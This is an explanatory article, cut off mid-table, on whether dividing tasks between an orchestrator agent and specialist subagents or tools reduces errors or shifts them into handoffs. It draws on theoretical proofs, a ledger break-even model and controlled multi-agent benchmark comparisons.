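# Does splitting work between an orchestrator and specialist tools reduce errors or move them?

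## What does it mean to split work, and how could an error be moved instead of removed?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Many AI systems put one such model in charge of other components. It divides a request into parts, passes them to ordinary programs or other models, and builds an answer from the results. Developers do this partly for speed and partly because they hope to reduce errors. That hope is reasonable, since a calculator doesn't make mistakes in long multiplication. But each division also adds handoffs between components, and errors can occur at each one. A divided system may therefore make fewer errors than one model working alone, about as many but in different places, or more.

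### One task, done two ways

Suppose someone asks how much the average rent in their city has risen since 2015, after inflation, and wants a paragraph to send to a friend. Answering requires searching for the 2015 rent, the current rent and a price index, calculating the increase, and writing a short summary.

One *agent* can do all of this. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Anthropic's 2024 guide *Building effective agents* uses the word in nearly the same way. Most of the actions are calls to *tools*, which are programs such as a search engine, a database or a calculator. The queries, the web pages, the calculator's output and the draft paragraph all accumulate in one *context*, the text the model can see when it produces its next output. A system like this is a *single agent*, however many tools it calls. *Towards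 a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also defines a single agent as one model running one sequential loop, with or without tools.

A *split system* has an *orchestrator*, an agent that divides the task, delegates the parts and combines the results. For the rent question, it might give the search to a *subagent* (a separate agent with its own context), send the figures to a calculator, and have another subagent write the paragraph. A *specialist* is any tool or subagent that receives delegated work.

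An orchestrator and its subagent usually exchange little information. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, an ordinary subagent starts without the orchestrator's conversation, unlike a "fork", which copies the whole conversation so far. The ordinary subagent has standing instructions, some tools and perhaps a file of project notes, but the orchestrator sends it only a single prompt. Whatever the subagent reads stays in its own context, and only its final message goes back. If the user asked earlier for one-bedroom flats and the orchestrator leaves that out of the prompt, the subagent will look up flats of every size. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that details tend to disappear over several such exchanges.

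A *handoff* is any transfer of work or results between components. A *handoff error* is an error that arises in that transfer, such as a wrong choice of specialist, a distorted instruction or a misread result. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses "handoff" more narrowly, to mean that a specialist takes over the conversation with the user. It uses "agents as tools" for the arrangement in which a manager keeps the conversation. The wider definition covers both arrangements.

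A model can only write a request to use a tool. The ordinary code around it, called the *harness*, runs the tool and controls what the model sees of the result. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, notes that some products use the term more broadly, for everything except the model.

An agent that calls a calculator counts as a single agent, even though it hands off part of its job. Experiments that give a model a tool can therefore also help show whether delegation reduces errors, and the natural comparison is the same model without the tool. When the specialists are subagents, the comparison is a single agent that can call the same tools itself.

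### What a specialist can add

A tool can supply something the model lacks. A search engine provides information that was in neither the model's training nor its context, and a calculator provides exact arithmetic. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) tested the benefit of a calculator on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. After equal amounts of training, a model with a calculator solved 56.6% of new puzzles on the first try, compared with 50.6% for the same model without one. But the calculator can't choose which numbers to combine. In a version of the model without the tool, planning errors became much more common when the puzzle had four numbers instead of three.

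*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) found a similar limit when models had to predict the output of code. Tool support fixed 58% of the failures that came from computation errors. Some of the remaining failures also involved a misread loop or branch, or an earlier mistake carried forward, which correct calculation did not fix.

A subagent that runs the same model as the orchestrator is a different case. It has the same knowledge and the same weaknesses, and what it mainly brings is a fresh context. Jiawei Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, turn this intuition into a proposition. Take a group of agents that all run one model and differ only in their instructions and tools. Now let a single agent play the roles in turn, switching instructions at each step. Under three conditions, the single agent produces exactly the same distribution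 of transcripts as the group:

- the tools give the same result for the same input;
- the choice of who acts next depends only on the visible history and the tool outputs;
- the model picks its words by a fixed rule, or both set-ups share the same random draws.

In the proof, both set-ups give the same model the same input at each step, so by induction their transcripts match. But the proof assumes that every role sees the whole history so far, and a subagent with a fresh context doesn't. The proposition therefore shows only that role names and separate copies of a model add nothing on their own. It doesn't show whether a fresh context helps by keeping out clutter or hurts by leaving out something the subagent needs. It also doesn't cover a subagent that runs a different model, which may bring knowledge or skill of its own.

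### Four fates of an error

Suppose the single agent gets the rent question wrong because it adjusts for inflation incorrectly. Several things could happen to that mistake once the work is split.

It could be *removed*. The calculator does the division, nothing else goes wrong, and the answer is right.

Splitting the work could move an error to another component. For example, the calculator divides correctly, but the orchestrator passes it the wrong two numbers. The answer is still wrong, and someone who inspected only the calculator would find no error.

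An error could be *amplified*. For example, the search subagent returns a price index for the wrong country, the orchestrator uses it to adjust every rent in the series, and the summary then explains a trend that never happened. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this cascading failure, in which a system stores a weakly supported result and feeds it to tools or uses it to justify later decisions, so the early error compounds. A test that marks each final answer right or wrong will often miss amplification, because an answer with one bad figure and an answer with ten both count as one failure.

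The error could also be *newly created*, meaning that the single agent would have answered correctly and the split system fails only because of a handoff, as with the one-bedroom flats.

A tool can remove some errors while moving others. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) gave seven models 1,000 competition mathematics problems, with and without a tool that runs Python code. Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with the tool, but results varied widely by model. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 45.1% to 64.4%, while GPT-4.1-mini fell from 30.0% to 28.7%. The researchers then used GPT-5 to look for flaws in the written solutions. With the tool, arithmetic errors became rarer, while faulty logic and unsupported assumptions became more common. Typically, a model checked many examples by brute force and treated the outcome as a proof. GPT-5 saw only solutions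 whose final answer was correct, so this is evidence that flaws moved within the reasoning, but it doesn't show where the remaining wrong answers came from.

Whether a handoff error does damage also depends on how readily the receiving component accepts what it gets. A *silent error*, a wrong result that looks like a normal one, gives the orchestrator no reason to check. A confidence figure could help if it has good *calibration*, meaning that stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a well-calibrated search subagent marks a hundred answers "80% sure", about eighty of them will be right. Xia and colleagues imagine an assistant that answers staff questions about company policy. It searches again when the results are thin, and it sends its draft to a human reviewer when a check of the draft is uncertain. Both steps depend on each component passing its uncertainty on to the next.

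### A fair test

It is tempting to judge a split system by its parts. A specialist that errs on 6% of its tasks looks much better than a single agent that errs on 20%. But the user receives the output of the whole system, so the whole system's error rate has to come first. Kim and colleagues express the comparison as a ratio:

$$A = \frac{E_{\text{split}}}{E_{\text{single}}}$$

where each $E$ is the share of tasks that the system fails. A ratio below 1 means that splitting reduced errors overall, and a ratio above 1 means that it added some. Only after that does it make sense to ask where the remaining errors arise.

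The comparison also needs a *matched budget*, meaning that both systems may use the same amount of computation, usually counted in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Otherwise, a split system may win only because it used more computation. *The Harness Effect* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. In the same measurements, the number of tokens accounted for about 80% of the variance in performance on a research test. A single agent given as many tokens as a multi-agent system would have nearly four times its usual allowance, and could use the extra tokens to search more widely or check its own answer.

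*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of tax decisions, shows how to do the matching. The researchers measure the average number of tokens the split system uses per case. Then, on practice cases kept separate from the real test, they adjust the single agent's limit until its token use is within 10% of that average.

### A worked example

The numbers that follow are invented. A single agent errs on 20% of tasks. A split system with the same budget picks the wrong specialist 5% of the time. Its specialist errs on 6% of what reaches it, and the orchestrator misreads 4% of the good results. The system succeeds only if all three stages go well:

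$$0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 = 0.857$$

So the error rate falls from 20% to 14.3%, and the ratio $A$ is about 0.71. Per 1,000 tasks, the losses look like this:

| Stage | Tasks that reach it intact | Error rate | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of specialist | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Specialist's own work | 950 | 6% | 57 |
| Reading of the result | 893 | 4% | 36 |
| Whole system | 1,000 | 14.3% | 143 |

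Handoff errors (the 50 and the 36) account for 8.6 of the 14.3 points of error. Splitting the work has made the system more reliable and changed the kind of mistake it makes. A developer would now gain more by improving the handoffs than by improving the specialist.

The advantage is fairly fragile. With the other rates fixed, it disappears if the specialist errs on more than 12.3% of its tasks, if the orchestrator picks wrongly more than 11.3% of the time, or if it misreads more than 10.4% of good results. Smaller increases are enough when they occur together. For example, doubling both handoff error rates, to 10% and 8%, makes the system err on 22.2% of tasks, even though the specialist is as good as before.

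A better single agent can also reverse the result. Even with a perfect specialist, this system would have an error rate of 8.8%, all from handoffs. If a single agent errs on only 8% of tasks, no improvement to the specialist could make the split system more accurate.

The success rate also depends on the number of delegated parts. The example has one, but the rent question could easily have three. If each part carried the same risks and all three had to be right, the success rate would fall to 63%. The actual rate would probably be higher because smaller parts should be easier, but handoff errors won't necessarily become less likely as the parts get smaller.

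The multiplication assumes that a wrong choice of specialist always ruins the task and that no later stage repairs an earlier mistake. Real agents sometimes notice their mistakes and try again. If the orchestrator caught half of its wrong choices and sent those tasks to the right specialist, the error rate would drop to about 12%, though the retries would use up some of the budget.

Each rate is also conditional on the stages before it. The 6% refers to tasks that reached the right specialist, and the 4% to results that were correct. The product is therefore exact even if the stages aren't independent. Multiplying scores from separate benchmarks for each component can give the wrong result, because the tasks that an orchestrator routes correctly may be the easy ones, and a specialist's error rate on those can differ a good deal from its rate on a general test.

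Even correct totals don't show what happened to each error. The single agent fails 200 tasks in 1,000 and the split system fails 143. All 143 may be among the 200, in which case splitting removed 57 errors and left the rest in place or moved them. Or the two sets may not overlap, and splitting may have removed 200 errors while creating 143 new ones on tasks the single agent got right. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to run both systems on the same tasks and compare the results task by task, preferably several times, since a model's answers vary between runs.

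## In theory, when should splitting the work lower the error rate?

The worked example assumed its error rates. In 2026, several groups published proofs or models that help explain where such rates come from. Their results differ but can all be correct, because they rest on different assumptions about how well an agent uses its context. Two of the proofs assume that an agent makes perfect use of everything in its context, and conclude that a split system can never beat an ideal single agent with the same information. Another paper models agents that use their context imperfectly, and in that model the split system does better if the task is long enough.

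### Why an ideal single agent can't lose

A summary can omit information about its subject, but it can't contain more than the original did. Tran and Kiela (2026) base their argument on this fact in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a task, $C$ the full context of a single agent, and $M$ the messages that agents in a split system pass to each other. The agents write $M$ from material in $C$, perhaps with some randomness, so $M$ gives no additional information about $Y$ to anyone who already has $C$.

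The next step needs a measure of information. The *mutual information* $I(Y;C)$ is the amount by which seeing $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. A standard theorem called the data processing inequality shows that processing can preserve this amount or reduce it, but never increase it:

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

Having more information doesn't automatically mean making fewer errors, so the proof has one more step. Take the best possible method for answering from $M$. An agent that holds $C$ can imitate it, by writing the same messages to itself and then applying the same method to them. It will be right exactly as often. Since imitation is only one of the methods open to that agent, its best method must be at least as good. With $P_e$ for the lowest error rate that anyone could achieve from some body of information,

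$$P_e(C) \le P_e(M)$$

In the rent example, a subagent that never receives the remark about one-bedroom flats can't reconstruct it. A single agent has the remark and could ignore it if that were better.

The proof assumes that $C$ contains all the information the subagents had, and that the single agent uses $C$ as well as any method could, since $P_e$ describes the best possible method and not any actual model. Tran and Kiela state the second assumption explicitly, as "perfect context utilization". Their tests also mostly favoured single agents, but the proof applies to real models only to the extent that they come close to this ideal.

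### What a message costs

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from decision theory and also calculates the loss from passing a message. It models a split system as a network of decision points. All the points share some information, such as the user's request and the retrieved documents. A point may also receive a private signal from outside the network, such as a tool's output. Messages travel forward through the network, and the last point chooses the action.

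Ao and colleagues compare this network with a central Bayesian decision maker, an idealised agent that sees all the information, works out the correct probabilities and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. They prove that without new signals from outside, no network can do better than the central decision maker. This result applies to a common design in which a planner, a worker, a critic and a reviewer all run the same model and read the same documents. Adding another role to such a team supplies no new evidence, so the designer is only choosing how to compress the evidence the team already has.

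The price of that compression has a simple formula under *logarithmic loss*, a scoring rule that charges a forecaster $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Confident mistakes therefore cost the most. If the final decision maker sees only the message $M$ instead of the full information $C$, the lowest achievable loss rises by

$$I(Y;C \mid M)$$

This is the information about the answer that $C$ contains and $M$ lacks. It is zero when the message keeps everything relevant, however short it is. Under the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability, the loss from using $M$ instead of $C$ is the average squared difference between the probabilities that $C$ supports and those that $M$ supports.

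Losses of this kind add up. If one agent summarises $C$ as $M_1$ and the next agent summarises $M_1$ as $M_2$, the total is

$$I(Y;C \mid M_2) = I(Y;C \mid M_1) + I(Y;M_1 \mid M_2)$$

Neither term can be negative, so a later summary cannot restore what an earlier one left out. A later agent would have to go back to the source to recover it.

Splitting work can lose all the information a decision needs, even when every message is accurate. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes an order for one of two connector types. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, another knows which type arrived, and the two are independent and equally likely. If each agent reports only its probability that the types match, both will report 50% whatever they have seen. These reports are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whether the order is right. If the agents report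 the connector types instead, the answer is certain. The difference in information is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 *nats*, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

Chu and Shen derive a formula of the same form for this loss and test it on a related task, in which two agents each see a noisy sensor reading and one part of a code. They built nine versions of the task, each with a different theoretical loss. With Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the measured loss differed from the formula by at most 0.02 nats. The formula covers only the loss from the message format, and a weak model's own mistakes add to it. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B differed more from the formula because it also made mistakes in estimating probabilities and reading the full evidence.

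### New information and better calculation

Both proofs assume that the available information is fixed, so they don't apply to a split system that brings in information the single agent never had. This could be a search result, a database record or the output of running some code. In Ao and colleagues' model, such an outside signal can lower the best achievable loss.

Ao and colleagues illustrate this with eight scheduling problems in which language agents had to assign service tasks to providers. A planner that worked from short reports about the providers got five right. A reviewer that saw the same reports and the planner's proposal also got five right. A second reviewer, which could open the full records, got all eight right after reading an average of 2.25 extra records. Eight problems is a very small sample, but they also calculated the best decision that the short reports could support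 in each case, and both the planner and the first reviewer had already made that decision. Their remaining errors came from missing facts, so more thought about the same reports would not have fixed them.

The benefit here comes from access to the records and has little to do with the number of agents. If a single agent could open the same records, it would receive the same signal, and the theorem would again apply to the comparison.

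A calculator can reduce errors without adding information. Its output follows from numbers already in the context, so an ideal decision maker would learn nothing from it. But real models make arithmetic mistakes, which the proofs exclude by assuming perfect calculation. Similarly, a subagent that runs a stronger model on the same documents may add no information in the technical sense and still find an answer that the orchestrator would have missed.

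### When the single agent isn't ideal

Real models also fall short of the ideal in how they read. They can overlook a fact in the middle of a long text, or lose track of an instruction that came many pages earlier. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing $C$ with a degraded version, $\tilde{C}$, which stands for what the model effectively takes in. The data processing inequality still guarantees that $I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$. It does not guarantee that

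$$I(Y;\tilde{C}) \ge I(Y;M)$$

because the messages came from $C$ and not from $\tilde{C}$. A subagent with only a few pages to read may notice and pass on a detail that a single agent would have missed among hundreds. At that point the proof no longer favours either system.

Tran and Kiela checked this by deliberately damaging the context of Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% a split system was ahead. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. Irrelevant sentences are closer to the clutter that builds up in ordinary use, so this test shows that a split system can overtake a single agent but not that it often does.

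*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect on coding tasks from the ContextBench benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B had to identify the next item to work on and the right type of action. With only its local view, it got both right in 63.3% of steps. When it also received another agent's full context, its accuracy fell to 29.4%. A short message from a larger Qwen model raised it to 77.5%. An ideal reader could not have done worse with the extra text, because it could have ignored it.

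Part of that gain came from having a larger model write the messages. When Qwen3.5-9B wrote them instead, accuracy was 56.5%, well above the result with the full context but below the result with no message. Messages could also do harm on tasks where the local view was nearly enough. On ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, the larger model's messages lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 65.3%. Xie and colleagues prove that even a message with all the relevant information can fail if the receiver can't use its form. A low $I(Y;C \mid M)$ therefore doesn't guarantee a good handoff between real models.

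### A break-even point

If long contexts cause errors and handoffs cause errors too, the better system is the one that suffers less in total. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, turn this into a model that gives actual numbers. A task is a chain of steps, and it succeeds only if every step does. Each step fails with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. Since multiplying many success rates is awkward, Anchan and Sen work with

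$$g = -\log(1-\varepsilon)$$

which allows them to add instead. For small error rates, $g$ is almost the same as $\varepsilon$, so a step that fails 5% of the time has a $g$ of about 0.051. To get back to the success rate of the whole task, one adds up the values of $g$ and takes $e^{-\text{total}}$.

In the model, $g$ rises with the number of tokens in the context, $c$. A single agent keeps everything it has seen in its context, so its later steps are riskier than its early ones. A split system starts a new agent with a short context, but every handoff adds a fixed penalty $h$ for what the handoff note fails to convey.

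Their running example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a handoff note takes 300. They choose plausible values for the rest:

$$g = 0.002 + 0.000005c, \qquad h = 0.02$$

At transaction $t$ the single agent has $1{,}000 + 400t$ tokens in its context, which gives $g = 0.007 + 0.002t$. That is 0.009 for the first transaction and 0.107 for the fiftieth. Over a ledger of $L$ transactions, the total is

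$$0.007L + 0.001L(L+1)$$

Now suppose that a new agent takes over after every transaction. The first has the same 0.009 as before. Each later agent sees 1,700 tokens (the description, a note and one transaction), for a $g$ of 0.0105, and the handoff adds 0.02. The total is

$$0.009 + 0.0305(L-1)$$

For ten transactions the totals are 0.18 and 0.2835, so the single agent succeeds about 84% of the time and the split system about 75%. But the single agent's total grows with the square of the length, while the split system's grows linearly. From the twelfth transaction onwards, carrying the long context adds more to the total per step than a handoff would. The split system's total stays higher until transaction 22 because of its early handoffs. At 50 transactions it succeeds about 22% of the time, against 6% for the single agent.

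Splitting multiplies the error rate by $A$, the ratio from the first section, which is 1.5 at ten transactions and 0.82 at fifty.

A handoff after every transaction is not the best way to split this task, however. Anchan and Sen show that for long tasks the best number of steps per agent is close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2h}{\lambda k}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the increase in $g$ per token and $k$ is the number of tokens per step. For the ledger this comes to about 4.5. Their formulas give the following success rates:

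| Transactions | Single agent | New agent for every transaction | New agent for every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | under 1% | 5% | 16% |

With five transactions per agent, the split system already does slightly better on a ledger of ten. The break-even point of 22 therefore applies to one rather wasteful way of dividing the ledger. A developer who tested only that division might wrongly conclude that splitting doesn't help with short ledgers.

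The model also shows why the proofs and the case for splitting don't really conflict. If $g$ stays the same however long the context gets, each handoff only adds error, and the single agent makes fewer errors at every length, as the proofs suggest. If $g$ rises without limit, a split system makes fewer errors on long enough tasks, however much error a handoff adds. If $g$ rises and then levels off, the result depends on how much error each new agent avoids over its whole run. If that total exceeds $h$, splitting reduces errors on long enough tasks, even if no single step would justify a handoff.

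Some of the model's simplifications matter. It assumes that agents never notice and repair earlier mistakes. It also uses the same $h$ for every handoff, although some notes are surely harder to write than others.

### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then ran the task with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. Each ledger started with a balance of 50,000. Most transactions could be worked out from the current balance, but two kinds referred to an earlier entry. A release returned an amount put on hold 3 to 12 transactions earlier, and a reversal undid a deposit or withdrawal from equally far back. Both gave only the earlier entry's ID, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note.

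The split system gave each agent five transactions instead of one. Before handing over to the next agent, each agent wrote a note with the balance, all open holds, and the IDs and amounts of the last twelve transactions.

To make a prediction, Anchan and Sen had to estimate the two quantities in their model. They estimated the effect of context length from 17,000 steps of the single agent, which got 2.7% of steps wrong when its context was under 2,000 tokens and 71% when it was over 36,000. To estimate the effect of a handoff, $h$, they used a separate set of 100 ledgers. The language model worked through twelve transactions and then did the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once in a new one that began with a note. After adjusting for the difference in context length, they estimated $h$ at 0.036 nats. From these measurements, their model predicted that the split system would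 start to outperform the single agent at ten transactions.

Both systems then processed the same 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. The single agent got the final balance right in 49% of ledgers at 20 transactions, 4% at 50 and 0% at 100, while the split system got it right in 64%, 18% and 10%. The difference at 20 transactions was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.049$), and the other two were clearer. The predicted success rates were within nine percentage points of the observed ones on a slightly different measure, which left out percentage fees because a wrong balance makes every later fee wrong too.

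Splitting reduced errors on this task, but the split system still fails on nine out of ten long ledgers, which is too often to be reliable. The ratio $A$ rises from 0.71 at 20 transactions to 0.85 at 50 and 0.90 at 100. As ledgers get longer, the split system's chance of success improves relative to the unsplit system's, but splitting prevents a smaller share of failures because both systems fail so often.

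The evidence for the model is weaker than the close fit suggests. Anchan and Sen settled the details of their analysis after all the runs had finished. They ran no tests near the predicted break-even point, and the uncertainty around that point, from 6 to 27 transactions, extends past their shortest test. The interval for $h$, from −0.10 to 0.18, includes zero, so the experiment can't show that handoffs do any harm, and the benefit of shorter contexts may account for the whole result.

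The notes probably contributed to that. Reversals reached back at most twelve transactions, and the notes listed the last twelve, along with every open hold. In effect, the designers knew in advance what the next agent would need. An orchestrator with an open-ended research task usually doesn't know this, so its handoffs should cause more errors.

The budgets did not match perfectly either. Both systems had a limit of 512 tokens per step, but the split system used extra tokens to write its notes. At 20 transactions it generated 1,611 tokens per ledger, twice as many as the single agent. By 100 transactions the two generated about the same number. The single agent, however, had to reread its whole context at every step, so at 100 transactions it processed 2 million input tokens per ledger, ten times as many as the split system. It also hit the per-step limit more often, in 5.1% of calls against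 0.13%. Leaving out every ledger on which either system hit the limit did not change which system did better. At 50 transactions, the split system still led by 16% to 2%.

Finally, this was one small model on one task, and even the same model can react to a long context in different ways. In an earlier pilot, Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Its rate of wrong answers rose only from 5.5% without the extra text to 6% with the most. But it left out the answer line that the instructions required in 25.5% of cases, compared with none without the extra text. Someone who counted only wrong numbers would see no reason to split this task, while the case for splitting would be much stronger for someone whose software needed the answer line. Even then, repeating the instruction next to the question might be a simpler fix.

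### Larger teams and stronger models

The ledger system is a chain, in which each agent hands over to the next. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) studies a tree, in which many agents answer the same yes-or-no question and each agent above them passes on the majority answer of its group. Its model includes three obstacles: an agent's context can hold only so many reports, receivers misread some messages, and similar agents tend to make the same mistakes. Without the context limit, one central agent that reads every report would do best, again because of the data processing inequality. With the limit, a slight advantage over guessing grows at each level of the tree on one side of a sharp threshold, and shrinks on the other until the final answer is no better than a coin toss.

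Suppose each group has three members whose errors are independent. If each answer is only slightly better than chance, taking the majority multiplies that advantage by 1.5. If receivers misread a share $q$ of the messages, this multiplies the advantage by $1 - 2q$. The advantage therefore grows only if $1.5(1-2q)$ is more than 1, so receivers must misread fewer than one message in six. Shared mistakes make this requirement stricter. Liu and colleagues tested their thresholds only in simulations that followed the theory's assumptions, so it is an open question how well the thresholds describe real language models.

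Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, ask instead how the balance changes as models improve. They use the *information bottleneck*, an established way of describing the trade-off between making a message short and keeping what matters in it. In the notation used above, a handoff helps when

$$H(C \mid M) > \beta \Delta$$

The left side is how much of the context the message leaves out, and $\Delta$ is the relevant information lost with it. The weight $\beta$ represents the receiving model's ability. A strong model has a high $\beta$ because it can handle clutter and use details, so a short message helps it little and an omission hurts its performance more.

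This is more an explanation than a forecast. Yu and colleagues assume, without measuring $\beta$, that it rises with a model's general ability. The left side also counts everything omitted as a benefit, including text that would have done no harm. Still, the idea implies that the same split should help weak models more than strong ones, which can be tested.

Yu and colleagues tested it on three models by comparing a split system with a single agent that followed the same plan but kept the full context. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where the first agent mainly has to tell the second where an object is, splitting raised the success rate by 19.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, 15.7 for GPT-4o-mini and 2.3 for Qwen3.5-27B. A single Qwen3.5-27B agent without the imposed plan did slightly better than the split system, at 90.3% against 89.5%. In a travel-planning task whose constraints,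 such as a budget, applied to the whole trip, splitting improved the two weaker models' results by 1.7 and 16.1 points but lowered Qwen3.5-27B's by 23.3 points. Even the strongest of these models is well behind the leading systems of late 2026. If the pattern continues, splitting would help those systems only on longer or more cluttered tasks.

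## Do split systems make fewer errors than a single agent in controlled tests?

In the largest controlled comparison so far, adding an orchestrator cut failures by 43% on one kind of task, raised them by 66% on another, and made little difference on average. Kim and colleagues first posted the study in December 2025 with 180 configurations, and a later version has 260. Each configuration is one model taking one benchmark in one of five arrangements:

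- a single agent;
- an orchestrator that directs three subagents ("centralized");
- three agents that work separately, with their outputs simply joined together ("independent");
- three agents that debate until they agree ("decentralized");
- an orchestrator whose subagents can also message each other ("hybrid").

The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every arrangement had the same tools. The table compares the scores of the single agent and the centralized system, averaged over the models. The last column is the ratio $A$ of the two failure rates, calculated from these scores.

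| Benchmark | Single agent | With orchestrator | Relative change in score | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | 0.57 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% | 1.00 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% | 1.02 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% | 1.03 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% | 1.10 |
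| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% | 1.66 |

Judging by the agents' logs, the extremes may be so far apart because only some tasks divide into independent parts. A financial question often does. The orchestrator could have one subagent check the regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third the effects on its operations, while the single agent worked through its sources one at a time and covered less. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. The orchestrator had one subagent handle the recipe and another check an inventory that all the agents could already see, so only the third subagent did necessary work.

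Kim and colleagues report overall average success rates of 46.6% for the single agent and 46.3% with an orchestrator. They describe these as averages over six benchmarks, but the numbers match the averages over the four benchmarks in the original study (finance, web research, office tasks and planning). With the two later benchmarks included, the averages are about 45.5% and 43.9%, and $A$ is about 1.03. The small gap is uncertain either way, since the later benchmarks had only 20 tasks per configuration.

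### How equal were the budgets?

Kim and colleagues say they matched the budgets at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but other figures in the paper don't fit that description. The single agent could take at most 10 steps. The orchestrator could run five rounds in which three subagents took up to three steps each, for a total of 45 steps, not counting the orchestrator's own. In practice, the single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the split system 27.7. The single agent also had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens. Since the two succeeded about equally often, the split system must have used about three times as many tokens.

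This probably favoured the split system, which makes the tie on average less impressive. It may also explain part of the financial result, since a single agent with 45 steps might have read more sources and closed some of the gap.

### What the "17.2 times" figure measures

People often quote a different finding from the study, that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and an orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. These figures can't be ratios of wrong answers. The single agent fails 53.4% of tasks, so even a system that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often.

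The figures come from a second measure, which Kim and colleagues call trace-level amplification. It uses the tokens in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. They calculated one value for each arrangement and applied it to every benchmark. Given this definition, it is a little odd that the highest value belongs to agents that never communicate and so have no coordination to fail.

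The ratios of failed tasks are much smaller. From the average success rates (37.0% for independent agents),

$$A_{\text{independent}} = \frac{1-0.370}{1-0.466} \approx 1.18, \qquad A_{\text{orchestrator}} = \frac{1-0.463}{1-0.466} \approx 1.01$$

The paper's text gives a range of 1.1 to 1.3 for this ratio, which fits the independent agents but not the orchestrator. Debating agents do slightly better than the single agent, at 0.98.

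Trace-level amplification was also a poor predictor of performance. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a system's score from properties of the model, the task and the coordination between agents. Amplification had no significant effect after controlling for the other factors ($p = 0.658$). Its effect seemed to vary with the single-agent score ($p = 0.022$), but this variation was not significant after correcting for testing 19 coefficients.

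### Some errors moved

The same logs give more direct evidence of errors changing place. Kim and colleagues sorted the errors they found into four types:

| Type of error | Single agent (range) | With orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted context | 15.8–25.2% | 8.3% |
| Contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 18.3% |
| Coordination failure | none | 1.8% |

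Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what, are handoff errors that a single agent can't make. They were rare with an orchestrator but rose to 12.4% when subagents could also message each other.

Split systems omitted context less often than single agents, even though handoffs easily lose details. One explanation is that single agents often overlooked facts in their own context, and an orchestrator combining several reports was more likely to use them.

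By this count, the orchestrator removed far more errors than it added, but it didn't raise the average success rate. Either many of the removed errors were harmless, or other failures replaced them, such as running out of steps before finishing.

### Stricter budgets

Tran and Kiela controlled computation more tightly by fixing the number of thinking tokens, which a model writes while it reasons and before it answers. A single agent could use all the tokens itself, while the agents in a team had to share them. Both answered *multi-hop* questions, which require a chain of facts, such as "Where was the director of this film born?" The systems had no tools, so they couldn't bring in new information.

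They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two sets of questions, FRAMES and MuSiQue. Two of the designs divide the question, either into ordered steps or into parallel subtasks. In a debate, two agents both attempt the whole question and then criticise each other's answers. These are the average accuracies:

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Ordered steps | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
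|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

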